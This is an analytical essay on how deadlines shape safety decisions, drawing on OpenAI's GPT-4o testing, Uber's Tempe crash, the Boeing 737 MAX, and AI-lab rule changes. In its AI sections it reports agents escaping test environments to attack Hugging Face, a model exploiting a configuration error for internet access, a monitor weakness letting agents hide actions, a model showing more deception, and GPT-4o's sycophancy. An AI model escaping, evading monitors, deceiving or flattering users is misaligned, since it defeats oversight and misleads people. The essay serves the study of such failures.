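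The team had prepared for the tight schedule. It rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, its representative had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

Having a substitute ready was a sensible way to take pressure off the result, because a tester could report a dangerous model without cancelling the launch. But the plan did not add time to find the danger or think about it. The team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that it would have limited time for its analysis. Many of the employees who disliked the schedule still expected the model to pass, which may have made the schedule easier to accept.

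OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the team's representative recalled the staff agreeing not to do it that way again.

### What OpenAI staff described in 2026

Two years later, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported a more direct conflict between safety work and a release date. According to the New York Times article, published on 29 September, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face.

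The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their worries, so the warning is well documented. The reporters do not make clear whether they also read the executives' reply or heard about it from the employees, who are unnamed because they were not authorised to speak. It is also uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

According to DT Next's reprint of the article, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes security reports seriously, has internal channels for them, and had slowed some AI development while it strengthened security. None of his quoted remarks addresses the exchange over release dates.

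Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. If the account is right, the warnings reached people with the power to act on them, so a lack of anyone in charge cannot be the full explanation.

Named outside researchers described a similar reluctance. Staff at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, said OpenAI did not act on his report of a flaw that exposed private chat logs until he contacted people he knew at the company. Neither Hacktron's staff nor Wardle blamed a launch date. These accounts make it more believable that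 OpenAI dismissed warnings, but they also suggest that deadlines were only part of the reason.

A few days after the Times article, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his central complaint, that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he believes it needs.

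Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson describing his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. This resembles Rasmussen's account, in which sensible people under steady pressure together produce an unsafe result. Robinson thought he should have stayed to push for a culture change, but Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. If so, haste leaves less time to fix the release process as well as to test each release.

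He also blamed the industry's pace for honest mistakes. HotNews.ro's *Plecare bruscă de la OpenAI. Critici dure pentru companie* reports that he cited Anthropic's admission that a configuration error had disabled some of its safety measures. Hurried work can lead to configuration errors like this one as well as to overrides.

Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow, careful planning and enough layers of protection that one human error cannot cause a disaster. Rasmussen's work supports the planning but complicates the advice about layers, because extra layers make it easier for people to weaken one without noticing any effect. Somebody therefore has to test each layer separately.

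OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its employees' reactions varied, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected several in his newsletter, thezvi. Joshua Achiam called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and said practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. A colleague who writes as "roon" defended *iterative deployment* as a massive success. Under this practice, OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards as problems appear.

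Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still accepted that companies must learn some things from experience, but he objected to shipping a product with known flaws when this speeds up the shipping but not the learning. His distinction is useful for judging whether to loosen the engineer's threshold. The team would learn something by loosening it for a small group of users while experts check what gets through. If the team loosened it for everyone two days before launch and nobody counted the misses, the change would mostly help get the product out.

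### When companies accepted a delay

Companies do sometimes stop work for safety despite deadlines, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards in the same month that the company froze changes to its training tasks. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, so reaching a set date was not enough. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

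This account is Anthropic's own, but in it the company admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place. Anthropic had accepted a considerable delay but spent too little of that time on evaluations.

OpenAI paused training twice after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked,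 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

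On 28 September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports a statement by the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, that the model had done poorly on tests of whether it behaves as intended and had shown more deception. This is the clearest public case of the company cancelling a launch because of test results. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. Having another model to launch may have made the decision easier, though this is a guess. The fallback plan in 2024 was meant to have the same effect.

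The pauses and the cancelled release show that OpenAI can put safety ahead of a deadline, but they are weak evidence of how it behaves under ordinary conditions. By September the Hugging Face attack had started a worldwide argument about AI safety, and another escape would have harmed the company far more than a late product. Rasmussen's theory predicts a strong push for safety after an accident, followed by a slow return of the old pressures. Anthropic's April effort is better evidence that a company will accept delay, because it came before Anthropic's own incidents.

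### How far to trust these accounts

Nearly everyone who has described these events has an interest in how they look. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article disclosed. Robinson hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as a fairly credible narrator because he came from outside Silicon Valley's usual circles, but notes that he led documentation and was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. He could see how little time the reports got, but was less well placed to judge whether a particular test was adequate. The companies want customers and governments to believe that they stop when they should.

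The people who speak out are also unlikely to be representative. Someone who thinks testing went well has little reason to call a reporter, and someone who thinks it went badly may be afraid to. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that in 2024 current and former staff accused OpenAI of using restrictive non-disparagement agreements to keep workers quiet. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company more recently dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The dismissals may well have made colleagues more careful about talking, though they don't show that OpenAI punished the researchers for raising concerns. The number of complaints could therefore greatly overstate or understate the number of hurried decisions.

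The week of testing for GPT-4o is credible because an OpenAI representative confirmed it, and the 2026 warnings about monitoring are credible because reporters read them. Achiam's agreement with Robinson carries some weight because he still worked for OpenAI when he criticised it. But the two episodes were two years apart, and both became news because something had gone wrong, so they cannot establish that OpenAI drifted from one to the other.

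OpenAI's own scheduling records would be better evidence. For each of the 12 launches whose safety reports Robinson oversaw, the company presumably knows how long it planned to test, how long it tested, and whether it delayed the launch when testing ran late. The records would also need to show which tests the team dropped, since automation could explain some of the shortening. If testers kept losing time and dropping tests while launch dates stayed the same, that would support Robinson's complaint without relying on anyone's opinion of the culture. The GPT-4o schedule would look more like an exception if OpenAI often delayed launches to allow for testing.

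## Late changes to safety functions: Uber's test car and the Boeing 737 MAX

AI companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to reconstruct a hurried safety decision, but official investigators examine serious transport accidents and can obtain recordings, internal documents and interviews. Two of their cases involve automated safety functions at companies that were in a hurry. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed a pedestrian after Uber had turned off or weakened several protections. In the other case, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly forced their noses down.

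### The last six seconds in Tempe

A Volvo XC90 hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 on a Sunday evening. The car had approached at about 45 mph, driven by software that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing. The only person in the car, an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The table follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

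| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
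| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Unknown" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | "Bicycle", directly in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; the software sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel |

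The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded the record of an object's movements whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

Uber knew that people cross roads where they shouldn't, and it relied on its operators to handle this hazard. It trained operators to watch for these people, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians on the job.

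### What Uber had turned off, and why

Uber had an engineering or operational reason for each of the main settings, and it changed all of them after the crash.

| At the time of the crash | Uber's reason | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were off while Uber's software drove | The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and settled the priorities with Volvo, so both systems stayed on |
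| The software waited one second before reacting to an emergency | False alarms could cause violent, needless manoeuvres | Uber had shortened the delay in steps and then removed it |
| One operator per car, instead of two | A new tablet made note-taking easy enough for one person, and Uber could run more cars | Two operators again, with a camera that detects when the driver looks away |

The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take hard braking (above 0.71 g) or very sudden braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her. If a collision was still avoidable after the delay, the car braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise, it only slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

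The delay probably mattered less than it appears to. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. By then, more than four seconds in which the software could have responded had already passed.

Volvo's own braking system had a better chance of preventing the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and in 17 of them automatic braking slowed the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to a pedestrian. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the scene on a closed course with a dummy and an ordinary XC90. The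 car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash too. Investigators calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

### The step that was missing

In change-management terms, Uber lacked a risk assessment that covered all the changes together. Each change could be defended by itself as long as some other protection remained. After Uber turned off Volvo's automatic braking, the remaining protections were Uber's own software and the two people in the car. In September and October 2017, Uber cut the two people to one. Then, in November, according to a Business Insider investigation, several engineers sent an email announcing that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or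 swerve hard by itself. They reasoned that the operator would already have taken over if the threat were real, although Uber had removed the second operator only weeks earlier.

That operator was a weak protection, and Uber could have measured how weak, because a camera in the car recorded her face. On the night of the crash she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. If emergencies came at random, she would have been looking away for about one in three. If a second person had been equally inattentive, with lapses unrelated to hers, both would have been looking away for about one in nine. In practice, colleagues' lapses are related, but a second person's presence also discourages watching television on the job.

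Uber managers rarely checked these recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Anyone assessing the switch to one operator could have treated that number as a warning.

No one had the job of making such an assessment. The group employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also handled the safety manager's duties. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

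### Would a change procedure have caught it?

Peer reviewers who saw only the braking change might well have approved it, because the engineers' worry about false alarms was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not record how many of these followed sudden braking, but a car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. To recognize the risk, reviewers would have needed to see the other changes too and ask what would stop the car if the operator was looking down.

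A track test is the step most likely to have exposed the problem. Uber already had a closed course and dummies, so it could have moved a dummy with a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and told the operator to do nothing. Because the software's classifications were unstable, the car might have passed one run by luck, but it probably would not have passed a few dozen. The test would have run the car as it would operate on the road, so nobody would have had to foresee how three separate decisions would interact.

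The employees told Business Insider that track testing was disorganised and that each team did it in its own way. One engineer said that a team might not know that another team had disabled a feature, or that a feature had failed on the track. If so, the people who approved the next change might not have seen the test results.

A staged release would probably not have revealed the danger. Uber's cars had already driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the authorities had recorded no pedestrian injuries on that stretch of road in ten years. A few weeks with one operator in a handful of cars would almost certainly have ended without a death. The trial could still have been useful if Uber had measured something more frequent than deaths, such as how long lone operators looked away from the road compared with those who had a partner.

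After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay in stages, shortening it while watching for unwanted hard braking and eliminating it when none appeared. The company reported no increase in false alarms, although by then its cars were running improved software and driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. So the trade-off that had justified the delay partly resulted from how fast and how widely Uber had chosen to drive its test cars.

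### The ride for the chief executive

Reporters found a motive that the accident report leaves out. Uber's self-driving group expected Dara Khosrowshahi, the company's chief executive since 2017, to visit Arizona in April 2018. The group's local leaders wanted to give him a glitch-free ride and were under pressure to launch a driverless service by the end of the year, according to Autofile, which relayed a New York Times investigation. The cars were far from ready. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo, a competitor, was averaging nearly 5,600 miles in California, though different roads and rules for intervening make the figures hard to compare.

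The timing in Business Insider's account suggests that a wish for smoother rides may have influenced the change. In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration at the end of the year. The engineers sent their email about emergency manoeuvres two days later. One employee pointed out that a car that doesn't brake hard gives a smoother ride. But the engineers gave only a safety reason in the email, and they may already have been planning the change, since two days is a short time to devise and agree it.

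Both motives could be real, since fewer false alarms meant fewer rear-end collisions and a more comfortable ride for the chief executive. When a change has a legitimate safety reason and also suits the deadline, the people who propose it will naturally write down the safety reason. An approver could ask whether the team would still want the change if there were no demonstration.

The evidence for schedule pressure is stronger for Uber's cut from two operators per car to one. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Shortly before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving operations, emailed the project's leaders to ask for the second person back, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*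 (2018). He also complained of accidents "nearly every other day", a far higher rate than the 37 incidents in 18 months in Uber's records. Those records cover only cars that were driving themselves, so he may have been counting minor damage and manual driving too.

Investigators and insiders disagree about how much the deadline mattered. The NTSB's 19 findings mention neither the demonstration nor a deadline. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, gave nearly the opposite explanation in a separate statement. He thought Uber had dropped the second operator partly because the tests were going so well, which is hard to reconcile with the intervention figures. Some of the employees who spoke to reporters blamed the wish to impress Khosrowshahi, while others blamed teams that did not talk to each other. Most of these employees were anonymous, and several clearly disliked their managers. The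 evidence shows that the deadline existed and that people felt it, but not that emergency braking would have stayed enabled without it.

Uber could have prevented the crash without settling whether the engineers were hurried, complacent or badly informed, because a track test would have exposed the danger in each case.

### Boeing's hidden software

Boeing's 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017 with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. MCAS used data from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, false data from a single sensor made MCAS force the aircraft into repeated dives, and the pilots eventually could not recover, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA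 failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The longest account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's investigators found that Boeing's engineers had relied on faulty and outdated assumptions about how pilots would react in such an emergency. They also found that Boeing had failed to install an alert that could have warned the crew, had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*), and had withheld crucial information from airlines and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

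Boeing and Uber both relied on people to rescue the system when it failed, but gave them too little help. Uber had removed the second operator from the car. The Lion Air pilots had little time, as the aircraft dived, to diagnose a fault in software that Boeing had not told them about. Risk assessment and approval, two early steps of a change procedure, both failed at Boeing. The assessment relied on an untested belief about pilots, and the approval was based on what Boeing chose to disclose.

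More review of the same kind might not have helped. The FAA was already an independent reviewer with the legal power to refuse, but a reviewer can only assess what the applicant reveals. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing after the agency's own inspectors had recommended otherwise. A well-informed reviewer would have needed to ask only the ordinary question of what MCAS does when its sensor is wrong.

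A simulator test could have answered that question before any passenger flew. Boeing could have fed a false reading from one sensor to crews who knew nothing about MCAS, and measured how long they took to recognise the problem and stop it. The crews would have needed to be uninformed, because a test with Boeing's own test pilots, who had been briefed on the software, would have shown only that an informed pilot can cope.

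A staged release would have had the same weakness as in Tempe. MCAS became deadly when a sensor failed, so a small first batch of aircraft could have flown for a long time without trouble. Rolling back the release by grounding every 737 MAX after the first crash would have prevented the second, but that required someone with the authority to act on one accident before its cause was beyond dispute.

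The committee's investigators put much more weight on schedule pressure than the NTSB did. Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and the investigators listed production pressure first among their themes, writing that it was "visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme. Yet when the committee summed up the causes in one sentence of *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), it listed the engineers' faulty assumptions, the management's lack of transparency and the FAA's weak oversight. Pressure to finish on time could help to explain each of these, but each could also have happened without it, since even a company with years to spare could misjudge how pilots react.

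Politics also affects how far the report can be relied on. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan. The investigators wrote that the crashes did not result from "a singular failure, technical mistake, or mismanaged event" (quoted in Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

### Where language models differ

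Some people who send dangerous requests to a language model are trying to defeat its classifier, and they will look for whatever a looser threshold lets through, whereas Herzberg was not trying to defeat Uber's software. Testing a car with a dummy on a track is therefore more reliable than testing a classifier with a fixed set of known bad requests, because a car that passes will probably still pass next month. The classifier's results may get worse as users learn its gaps.

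A crash is also obvious, and Uber stopped its road tests in every city the next day. The service in the running example might have no comparable event to prompt a rollback. Investigators would also have less evidence. They could tell from the car's logs how Uber's software had classified Herzberg and predicted her path at each moment, whereas a language model's developers often cannot give a comparable account of why it answered as it did.

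Uber could put a second person back in every car, but no company can have someone watch each of 10 million daily sessions. Uber's case is more comparable to AI agents that a person supervises. Reviewing earlier research, the NTSB noted that people become worse at catching an automated system's failures when it seldom fails. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode before the crash. A programmer who has approved several hundred harmless commands from a coding agent is in much the same position. Before a company removes another safeguard because "a human is watching", it should measure how often that person is paying attention.

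## Changes to prompts, releases and safety rules at AI companies

Most of the evidence about changes at AI companies comes from the companies, which often published it after users or critics had complained. The table lists the best-documented cases. Time pressure is clearest in Anthropic's change to its testing interval, where a safety rule set the deadline.

| Change | Who made it | What became of it | How outsiders learned of it | Evidence of time pressure |
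|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | One xAI employee, without asking | xAI reverted it once users complained | Users read the prompt | None |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Someone who bypassed review | xAI had reversed it by the next day | Users saw irrelevant answers | None |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI, after its usual tests | OpenAI began a rollback after four days | Users noticed the flattery | A fast release, but no known deadline |
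| Anthropic's testing interval, October 2024 | Company leaders | No announced reversal | Anthropic published it | Anthropic blamed a schedule that rushed tests |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | Company leaders | No announced reversal | Anthropic published it | Critics infer it from the dates |
| OpenAI's rival-release clause, April 2025 | Company leaders | OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in 2026 | OpenAI published it | Competition, which OpenAI acknowledged |
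| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | Company leaders | No announced reversal | Anthropic published it | Competition, which Anthropic acknowledged |

### Two edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users of Grok noticed a new line in its system prompt telling the chatbot to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee thought the line would help and added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

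xAI let users read Grok's prompt, and Babuschkin said the episode showed the system working as it should. Openness did expose the change, but only after it was live and because strangers happened to look. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. That is a good argument for a technical barrier, since a newcomer is the person least likely to know an unwritten rule.

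At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes and edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI announced the next day that it had investigated and reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. The company did not say who had made the edit or how that person had avoided review.

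Nobody has shown that a deadline contributed to either edit. xAI had released Grok 3 a week before the February incident, after building it very quickly, so its staff may have been stretched, but Babuschkin did not offer that as an excuse. The 3:15 a.m. edit could have been made by someone rushing to finish a job or by someone who didn't want to be noticed.

Neither edit is known to have removed a protection against dangerous requests, but the same access would let an employee delete a safety instruction just as easily.

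xAI promised three fixes in May, which VentureBeat listed. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code; add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review; and have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed. Enforced review should have stopped both edits, provided that xAI's systems refuse any change without a second person's approval. A written rule alone would not have been enough, since the person in May had already ignored one.

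Publishing and reviewing prompts can both miss changes that affect Grok's answers, because a prompt is only part of what the model reads. Software upstream of the bot can decide which posts and instructions reach the model. An engineer who changes that software can alter Grok's answers without changing the published prompt, so prompt reviewers would not see the change. Of the three fixes, only the monitoring team could catch such a failure, because it checks the answers, but users would already have seen them. To prevent the failure, xAI would have to require the same review for all code that affects what the model reads.

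### OpenAI ships an update that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through the company's review but still made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people's mental health.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had released it anyway, so the case involved a decision not to act on a warning as well as a technical mistake.

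The technical mistake came from a combination of changes. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Unlike Uber, OpenAI tested the combination before release, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

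OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. People often enjoy flattery, so a test that measures approval tends to favour a flattering model. The looser threshold in the running example would do well in such a test for a similar reason.

The launch rules also gave little weight to the testers' unease. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but it used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. The people deciding were therefore weighing good scores against a vague feeling. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its metrics over its testers.

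The decision to launch looks worse now than it would have at the time. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing turns out to be wrong. If they feel this way about most updates, launching was a reasonable decision that turned out badly. With a log of testers' doubts and what happened after each release, the next decision-maker could judge how seriously to take such doubts.

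OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit shows that a setting people can change in minutes is also useful in an emergency.

Afterwards, OpenAI changed its launch criteria, promising to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected users to notice little. A worried tester can now cite a rule, but the changes do not specify how strong a hunch must be to stop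 a launch, and the same managers may still have to decide that shortly before a release.

OpenAI does not mention a deadline in either explanation, but days before the rollback one of its employees boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly. More time might not have helped unless someone had used it to find out what was bothering the testers, because another week of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores.

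### Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard

The prompt edits and the GPT-4o update changed a product, but a company can also change the written rule that the product has to meet. A release that would have broken the old rule then complies with the new one, so there is no violation to report.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes a security standard to prevent theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without safeguards. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that the standard must guard against. The old version explicitly left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new version left out all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders whom a state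 had compromised. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company announced on 22 May that it had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the weapons danger at this level to large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for almost any request, than through theft of the model's weights. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote.

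Critics doubted that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders was minor. Anthropic had not made clear how many of its staff the term covered, and if it covered most engineers, the exclusion would be large. Criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's account, so a system that an employee could steal from may also be open to outsiders. One stolen copy could also spread to many people, an outcome that Anthropic itself was worried about.

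The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and lowered it just before it had to comply. The dates fit that explanation, but also others. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. It also said at the time that it had chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, without being sure that the model needed it. Over the month as a whole, the company was adding protections. Outsiders could not settle the matter without a security assessment from before 14 May, so the claim that Anthropic lowered the standard under pressure from the launch remains an allegation.

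The record of another change was harder to find. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but later dropped the promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main version history did not explicitly flag this, although a marked-up copy of the policy on the same page did. In the full change log, under March 2025, Anthropic now explains that it dropped the promise because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The reason is plausible, but someone who read only the main version history would not have known that the promise was gone.

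### Rules that depend on competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. To lower them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

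Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One problem is that the least careful developer would set the level of safeguards for everyone else. Suppose five companies adopt the same clause and a sixth releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. Each of the five could weaken its safeguards to just above the sixth's level and still meet the condition of being more protective. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge its own contribution and could conclude that it was small.

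In its favour, OpenAI wrote the conditions for exceptions before it needed them. A company that first considers exceptions on the day a competitor launches will be under much more pressure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also explained that the company was relying more on automated tests because they could keep up with more frequent releases, and that it planned deeper expert studies to check the results. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

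Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause training. PC Gamer quotes the original version, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the pledge always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic had already widened the exception in the policy's second version, from October 2024, to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

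Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: it could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and no company could achieve the strongest security it might need alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company cited "heightened competition" in a statement that Firstpost relayed.

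Williams and Freund add that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Individual testers face the same incentive before any launch. A rule that attaches severe consequences to bad news may discourage people from reporting it, so a milder rule could lead to more honest reports.

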